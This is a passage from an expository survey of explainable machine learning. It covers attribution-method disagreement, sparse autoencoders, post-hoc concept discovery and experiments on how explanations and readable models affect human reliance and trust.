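In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues studied conflicts between explanations of the same prediction. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had encountered such conflicts. The researchers compared six methods, including LIME and a version of Shapley attribution, on records of defendants and borrowers, news articles and photographs. The methods often differed in the top features they picked, or in the order or signs of those features. When shown conflicting explanations, many practitioners fell back on a favourite method or did not know how to decide.

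The study measured agreement, which is not the same as faithfulness. The lender's model shows how methods can disagree without any of them making a mistake. For the applicant with 60 points:

| Question | High debt | Late payments |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the feature add to the baseline on its own? | 10 | 20 |
| How much does it add on average over both orders? | 25 | 35 |
| How much would the score fall without it? | 40 | 50 |

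Gradients also give 40 and 50 for this applicant if $a$ and $b$ can vary continuously. All three rows are correct answers to different questions. Conversely, methods that agree could all be wrong in the same way.

In *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence is not Post-Hoc Explanations*, Swamy, Frej and Käser (2025) argue that, because post-hoc methods systematically disagree, researchers should stop trying to explain black boxes and design neural networks that are interpretable from the start. The disagreement is a good reason not to present one method's output as the explanation of a prediction, but a weaker reason to abandon post-hoc methods, because an analyst who has settled on a question can often tell which method suits it.

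### An impossibility theorem

The two lenders' models have the same attributions at one point but behave differently elsewhere. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and linear if the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions. Shapley attribution has both properties, as does integrated gradients, a popular method that adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

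Suppose someone uses the attributions to decide between two hypotheses about a model, for example that a higher income would lower an applicant's risk or that it would not. If the model could be any member of a sufficiently rich class, which neural networks easily satisfy, then in the worst case

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{first is true}) + P(\text{right} \mid \text{second is true}) \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives exactly 1, so the attributions are no better than guessing. Models that behave in opposite ways can have the same attributions.

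This result concerns the worst case. It does not show that attributions usually mislead people about the networks they actually train, which may be much better behaved than the worst networks in the class. It also does not cover LIME, because LIME's weights need not add up to the prediction (the first fit above needed a constant of −7.5), though this is hardly an advantage. Bilodeau and colleagues' practical advice agrees with the reply to Rudin. They recommend defining the question first and then running the model repeatedly on relevant inputs, which can work better than more complicated attribution methods.

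### Sparse autoencoders

Attribution methods explain a prediction in terms of its inputs. Researchers also want to know what a language model's internal numbers represent, but superposition makes this hard. Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by training sparse models. A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo superposition in a finished model by re-expressing its internal numbers as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero at any moment.

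The autoencoder is a small separate network. It turns the model's internal values $x$ at one layer into feature activations $z$, and then rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets small or negative values to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, plus a penalty that grows with the activity of the features.

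The earlier example of superposition stored three concepts in two units, as the pairs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an autoencoder has three features, one pointing along each pair. When the model's values are (1, 0), multiplying them by the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The autoencoder sets the negative results to zero, so only the first feature is active. Each of the other two concepts likewise activates only its own feature. The autoencoder does this without labels for the concepts. In practice, autoencoders handle far more values and features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) turned the 2,304 values at one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B into 73,728 features, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time.

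The features have no names at first, so a language model usually reads passages that activate a feature and writes a label for it. If the label is right, the feature should be useful for detecting the concept in a text. It should also be useful for steering, which means setting the feature to a high value while the model being explained writes, to make the concept appear.

### Tests against simpler methods

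In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders with other methods for detecting concepts and steering, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of autoencoder features and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. One of the other methods, difference in means, subtracts the Gemma model's average internal values for texts without the concept from its average for texts with it. The resulting direction is used for both detection and steering.

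A language model gave each steered text three marks from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so a zero for any of them makes the score zero. Detection is measured by AUC.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
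| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The first autoencoder row is a slightly unfair comparison, because most of the other methods had 144 labelled texts for each concept and the autoencoder had none. Using those texts to choose the feature greatly improved detection, but only to the level of a program that counts words without looking inside the model. It did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues accept that the feature labels are partly to blame, because they tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts.

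Better labels do help with steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the tags that people attach to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and kept the 50 best-scoring matches. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature. On the tags of several forums, the autoencoder then came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but stayed below prompting. This shows that some features control what their labels describe, but not that autoencoders match LoRA, because the LoRA score was measured on AxBench's own concepts. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on those concepts, so LoRA might have done so too.

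Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test of detection in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. They trained some simple classifiers on the model's internal values and others on the autoencoder's features. For each task, they picked the classifier that did best on validation data, first with the autoencoder classifiers included and then without them. An autoencoder classifier was picked for 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average result on test data, presumably because some had done best on validation data by chance.

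Autoencoders brought no average gain with few examples, very unequal classes or wrong labels, and they often did worse under a distribution shift. The researchers had expected them to do better under these harder conditions, because a small set of meaningful features might keep a classifier from fitting noise. The same reasoning favours guidance when data are scarce. In one distribution-shift task, classifiers learned to spot the phrase "living room" in English sentences and were then tested on sentences in a different language. One of the eight features the autoencoder's classifier used had a label about materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on the shifted data by 0.024.

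Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find a model's real features. Nobody knows the real features of a language model, so they made artificial data from 3,200 known features. Each data point was 100 numbers long and combined about 20 of these features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%, nearly all of them common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct a model's internal values fairly well using features that aren't the model's real ones.

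On real language models, autoencoders with one component kept random or close to random scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well labels described the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making precise edits. This result discredits the usual measures more than the features. In one version that lost only 6% of reconstruction quality, each feature's direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start, which left a lot of room to learn.

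Overall, the tests favour simpler methods over autoencoders for any concept that someone can name and illustrate with examples. The main remaining reason to use autoencoders is to find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

### What guidance cannot provide

Explanation after training works on models that already exist. LIME only needs to be able to run the model, so an outsider can apply it to a system whose owner will not share the parameters. Autoencoders need access to the model's internal values, but training them takes little compute compared with building a readable model. Korznikov and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 500 million tokens, which took about 12 hours on one processor, whereas Steerling-8B needed about 2,700 times as many tokens. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results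 on average, even if it is opaque. If it is opaque, a post-hoc method is the only way to examine a prediction.

Explaining a model after training also doesn't change its accuracy, as long as people only observe the model. Steering the model can affect accuracy, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe it as "controlled damage".

The most distinctive advantage of explaining a model after training is that it can reveal things nobody specified. Designers can write constraints and penalties only for what they already suspect. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On websites about the same two subjects, the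 classifier was right only 57% of the time. Few people would have thought to forbid the word "Posting" in advance, but developers who know about it can remove it and retrain the model.

A model may also have learned something true that people do not know. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such knowledge in AlphaZero, the chess program that taught itself. They searched its internal values for directions that separate the line of play it prefers from slightly worse alternatives, and treated each direction as a candidate concept. Each candidate had to contain information that human games lack. It also had to be teachable, meaning that a weaker version of the network could study example positions and then choose AlphaZero's moves in new ones.

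Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better the second time. The result is suggestive but could be luck, since all four would improve one time in 16 if each were equally likely to improve or get worse. The study also had no comparison group, so the players might have gained from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The researchers had no names for the concepts and taught them by example, so a player could learn to find the move without being able to say what the concept was. Still, guidance could not have produced these lessons, because nobody knew the concepts when AlphaZero was trained.

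A recent example for language models is Anthropic's Jacobian lens, introduced by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which each output changes with each input. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how the model's internal activity affects its eventual output, averaged over many contexts, to identify concepts the model is "poised to verbalize". Unlike a saliency map, which covers one prediction, this average can pick out a concept that the model has not yet put into words and may never express.

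The researchers compare the resulting set of concepts to the global workspace. In this theory of the brain, a small part of the brain's activity is available for report and deliberate reasoning, while the rest stays automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the idea with thoughts that people can describe and control, such as a plan to go shopping. If the comparison holds, the model is organised in a way that no concept list or architectural constraint had specified.

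The lens is limited by its design. It averages effects across contexts, so an effect that raises the chance of a word in half of all contexts and lowers it in the other half cancels out. A computation with no words attached would not appear either, and by the researchers' own account most of the model's processing lies outside the set. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) examined the claim from outside the company. They exchanged questions with one of the original paper's authors as they worked, and that paper changed partly in response, so their commentary is closer to a peer review than to an independent replication.

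## What people understand and trust under each approach

A lender with a readable model, or a faithful explanation of an opaque one, still needs its loan officers to make better decisions with it. Researchers test whether people make better decisions by giving them the same task with different kinds of help.

### Four outcomes that can come apart

A loan officer might become better at predicting what risk the model will give a new applicant, catch more of its mistakes, or make more accurate final decisions. Or she might simply say that she trusts the model more. According to *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 papers, experimenters often measure reliance by what people do, but they usually measure trust with questionnaires, few of which are standardised.

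More trust is no gain when the model is wrong. Suppose the question is whether a borrower will default, so that rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one. If the model is right with probability $a$, and the officer follows right advice with probability $r$ and wrong advice with probability $w$, then

$$\text{accuracy of officer and model together} = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

Suppose the model's advice is right 80% of the time ($a$), and the officer accepts 85% of its right advice ($r$) and 45% of its wrong advice ($w$). She is right 79% of the time. If an explanation makes her 10 points more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong, her accuracy rises to 85%, although she is no better at telling good advice from bad. If a recession cuts the model's accuracy to 50%, the same extra trust has no effect on her accuracy, and below 50% it makes her less accurate.

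Appropriate reliance means that people usually accept the model's advice when it is right (a high $r$) and seldom when it is wrong (a low $w$). *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that the combined accuracy of person and model cannot show whether people are judging the advice better or just accepting good advice more often. Experimenters therefore have to look separately at the cases the model gets wrong.

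### The same model with its weights shown or hidden

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two features or eight. Some people saw the weights and others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

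People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict, but they followed it no more closely than other people followed the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate on ordinary apartments than the people using it. In the first experiment, people said they were slightly more confident in the two-feature model with visible weights, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but their estimates did not reflect this.

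The researchers also included apartments that the model overpriced. The model added \$350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at \$700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The result held in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

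In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they knew there would be a model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction $m$:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the first estimate and $u_2$ the final one. Someone who moves from \$800,000 to \$900,000 after seeing a prediction of \$1,000,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. This time, seeing the model's weights did not make people worse at correcting its prices for the apartments it overpriced.

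Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they showed some people a message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the message, people again corrected the model less if they saw its weights, but this difference disappeared when the message was shown. This supports the researchers' explanation, although the message also told people almost exactly where the problem was.

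The weights were still useful to the researchers, who had used them to identify which apartments the model would overprice. Someone checking a model before release can spend a day working out what each weight implies, but a user deciding a case may look at the weights for only a few seconds. A readable model could therefore help a lender's auditors much more than its loan officers.

The participants were members of the public, and the experiments covered one kind of model and one task. The black-box model also came with no explanation, so the results do not show how a readable model compares with an explained black box.

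### Concept bottleneck models with 705 users

Concept bottleneck models base their predictions on human-named concepts, which users can read and correct. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested these models with 705 people across two studies. One group classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". Another sorted photographs of sparrows into two species, using concepts such as "striped chest".

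Each person classified ten items and received no feedback. The model got eight of these items right and two wrong. The researchers randomly assigned people to four kinds of support. The table gives the percentage of items that people classified correctly.

| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Model's label only | 81 | 79 |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and editable concepts | 83 | 83 |

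On emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, and they did not differ significantly from one another. On birds, people with concepts did significantly better than people with no support, while people with only the label did not. However, neither concept group differed significantly from the label-only group, so the bird study does not establish that concepts help more than the label alone.

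Bogani and colleagues did find a significant advantage over labels after excluding the 30 of 86 people who could edit the concepts but never did. Accuracy in that group rose from 83% to 86% (p = 0.049). But people who chose to edit may already have been more careful, and the researchers could not remove equally careless people from the label-only group. They reply that the same exclusion made no difference on emails, so self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. This only partly answers the concern, because care may help more when the evidence is a visible stripe than when it is the tone of an email.

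The evidence on whether concepts help people catch the model's errors is mixed. On emails that the model got wrong, people with fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people with only the label, a difference that was only just significant. On birds, accuracy improved significantly only on photographs that the model got right, rising from 74% without support to 90% with fixed concepts. The overall figures imply that on the birds the model got wrong, unaided people were right about 70% of the time and people with fixed concepts about half the time. That difference was not significant, but it suggests over-reliance. People with editable concepts were right on 60% of these birds.

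People mostly edited concepts that the model had detected wrongly, but they left most of its mistakes in place. On birds, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correctly detected ones. On emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. The simulated corrections described earlier replaced predicted concepts with recorded labels, as if an expert had checked each one. Real users left two thirds of the mistakes on birds, even though there were only six concepts and the researchers had picked photographs that showed all six. When people edited at least one concept for a bird, they were right 88% of the time, compared with 79% when they edited none. On emails, editing made no significant difference.

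Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the groups in either study. Agreement that the model could outperform a human novice was slightly lower among people who edited concepts than among those who saw only labels. Perhaps editing concepts made them notice the model's mistakes. If so, lower trust could be a sign that the concepts were working as intended.

The studies compared concepts with bare labels, not with post-hoc explanations. They give some support to showing people concepts, but do not show that a concept bottleneck helps people more than an ordinary network with a post-hoc explanation. Earlier evidence is limited. Bogani and colleagues criticise a 2025 study of concept bottlenecks in which each group of non-expert users had only 13 people, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* describes another experiment in which revealing the concepts did not improve accuracy.

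### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

Many experiments have reported that explaining a model after training improves people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that in nearly all of these experiments, the model would have done better alone than people did with its help. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that persuaded people to agree with the model more often would have raised their accuracy.

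To remove this shortcut, Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 recruits judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. On beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's prediction and its confidence (the probability it gave to its answer) were right 89% of the time. Highlighting the words that most influenced the prediction did not significantly change their accuracy, which was 88%.

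That small change in the total is the net result of two larger, opposing changes. On beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the law questions, the researchers had written a short argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones, so when the model was wrong, people also saw an argument for its answer.

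Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about one, people who saw the explanation were 5% more accurate than people who saw only the model's confidence. People could easily spot most of the model's mistakes on these reviews, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that, after seeing a few, they learned to rely on the model less.

They also tried explaining two possible answers whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with those predictions less often, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting a prediction helps only if the person can work out the right answer. Higher-quality explanations written by experts did not solve this problem either, though people liked them. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw expert-written explanations of this kind said the model's assistance helped, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

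One way to reduce over-reliance on a model is to make its advice harder to accept. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites evidence that this "cognitive forcing" works but takes people more effort. Similarly, people in the third apartment experiment gave their own estimate before seeing the model's prediction. A lender could do this with either a readable model or a black box with explanations.

### Readable and post-hoc explanations on the same tasks

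Comparing the two approaches directly requires giving people the same task with a readable model and with an explained black box. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) did this for image classifiers, in 19 studies with 50 people each. It used Grad-CAM, one of the saliency-map methods described earlier, to represent post-hoc explanation.

The other three methods were networks designed to be interpretable. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image and displays that evidence as a map for each class. ProtoPNet compares parts of the image with prototypes, patches of training photographs that it treats as typical of a class. ProtoTree makes similar comparisons at each branch of a decision tree.

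In one task, people saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and tried to pick the correct one, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers hid the names of the classes so that people had to use the explanations. The table gives percentages for photographs of birds.

| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct class picked when the model was right |
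|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (post-hoc) | 72 | 67 | 71 |
| BagNet | 76 | 58 | 46 |
| ProtoPNet | 73 | 54 | 55 |
| ProtoTree | 66 | 63 | 34 |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. On birds, they believed the largest share of wrong predictions with Grad-CAM, but they also picked the correct class from four most often with Grad-CAM. On ImageNet photographs, they believed a smaller share of wrong predictions with Grad-CAM (55%) than with BagNet (64%). Neither approach was consistently better.

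When the model misidentified a bird, explanations hardly helped people find the correct class, which makes them a poor safeguard against the model's errors. People picked the correct class 26% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32% with BagNet.

BagNet also shows that a simple rule can be hard to use. It always predicts the class whose map contains the most evidence, so people could in principle read its prediction from the four maps. They identified the prediction only 50% of the time when it was right and 30% when it was wrong, compared with 69% and 54% for Grad-CAM. The maps for BagNet's leading classes apparently looked too similar to compare by eye.

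ProtoTree, a prototype model, scores how closely a patch matches a prototype, but its scores had almost no relation to people's judgement, with a correlation of 0.06. People could still follow the steps of the reasoning, since they answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the experiment treated prototype models unfairly. It hid the scores that these models use to weigh each match and asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which tend to be unreliable. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because people in pilot studies found the full versions overwhelming. ProtoTree, for example, has 511 decision points, and participants worked through only the last two. The criticism about the hidden scores is fair, but a model is not very readable if people can use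 it only after someone removes most of its reasoning. Bird experts might have done better than the online workers who took part.

People said they would give up some accuracy to get explanations, even though the explanations did not reliably help them recognise mistakes. On average, they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones such as driving.

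### How much direct evidence there is

Experiments like this one, in which people use both a readable model and an explained black box, are rare. Kim and colleagues' comparison is from 2021 and covers only images, and more recent work has mostly compared giving people explanations with giving them none.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares the two approaches on tabular data, without human participants. It builds an additive predictor from a black box's explanations and measures how well it performs. The black box had an AUC of 0.917, a readable additive model trained directly on the data had 0.900, and the predictor built from Shapley attributions had 0.895. The explanations therefore contained nearly as much information about the task as the readable model, while the lender could keep the black box's extra accuracy. This supports explaining after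 training if people can extract the information, but the human experiments give reason to doubt that they can, from either explanations or readable models.

Recent meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, find that explanations add little. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) finds that people do better with an explained model than with no support, but only slightly better than with an unexplained model. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a broader analysis of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

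Language models can now write explanations in ordinary prose, but it isn't clear that these help people make more accurate predictions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people made predictions from census and student records with the help of a model. The style of explanation affected how often they followed the model but had no significant effect on their accuracy. People followed the model somewhat more often when it gave a neutral or mildly persuasive explanation than when it gave a prediction alone.

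### What stated trust measures

People tend to trust AI systems more when they are more explainable, but the link is weak. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The studies included both interpretable models and post-hoc methods such as LIME, and the overall figure does not separate them.

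Trust only partly predicts behaviour. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study of 223 dermatologists classifying skin lesions, in which stated trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on the model. Those with very high or very low trust tended to rely on it too much or too little. The same paper cites an experiment in which 63 surgeons and physicians rated explanations in a clinician-friendly format higher for trust and usability than raw plots of Shapley attributions. Such ratings can help a designer choose a display that doctors will use, but they do not show that doctors make better decisions with it.

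Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to explanation. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), telling people how predictions had turned out increased their trust without a matching gain in performance. Making the model interpretable also had a minimal effect on performance.

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) reports that laypeople's trust in an explanation depended on how faithful it was to the model, while experts' trust depended on how well it agreed with their own knowledge. Experts who judge this way will catch an explanation that cites an absurd cue. But they may also accept an unfaithful explanation that matches the textbook, or reject a faithful one because the model has found a pattern unknown to their field.

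### Whether tested accuracy is enough

If explanations and readable models improve people's decisions so little, users may not need to understand a model. Some philosophers hold that thorough testing can justify trusting it, a view called reliabilism. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) examines two versions of this view for medicine.

Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because randomised trials have shown that patients who take them do better, and that demanding more of a machine-learning model would be a double standard. He wants trials that measure benefits to patients, since a more accurate diagnosis does not always lead to better health. In 2021, Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma proposed broader grounds for trust, including checks of the model's robustness, its record of successes and failures, and expert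 knowledge.

Grote replies that a model's results carry over to new conditions less reliably than a drug's. A drug that works in one hospital will usually work in another that treats similar patients, but a model can fail in another hospital in the same city because the cameras, patients or labelling habits differ. His example is a network for detecting eye disease that had outperformed specialists in earlier tests. When a hospital in Thailand used it, bad lighting made many photographs too poor for it to grade.

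This is a good argument against relying on a single test, but a weaker one for readability. Testing in the new hospital revealed the lighting problem, which reading the network's computation beforehand might not have. Grote himself says transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work under new conditions. Understanding helps most when the test data have the same fault as the training data, as with the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. Clinicians found that fault by reading the model, without putting anyone at risk. A trial of the kind London recommends could also have exposed it, but perhaps only after some patients had gone without the care they needed.

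Grote also objects that a doctor cannot judge from a model's good average accuracy whether to accept its prediction for a particular patient. Without knowing what evidence the model used, she may have to either defer to it or ignore it. He prefers networks with some readable parts, such as one for mammograms that imitates how radiologists reason from earlier cases. But he assumes that seeing the evidence helps people decide when to override a model, and the experiments have mostly failed to show this. He cites the apartment experiments as a warning that explanations can overload doctors, but the participants were looking at a readable model, so the warning also applies to his proposal.

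A reliabilist could accept that doctors need help with individual cases and still ask for the same kind of evidence that the help works. A hospital could randomly assign doctors to a prediction alone, a readable model, or a black box with post-hoc explanations, and compare how often each group correctly overrides the model. In 2023, Grote knew of no study that had tested whether post-hoc explanations benefit medical professionals in realistic clinical settings.
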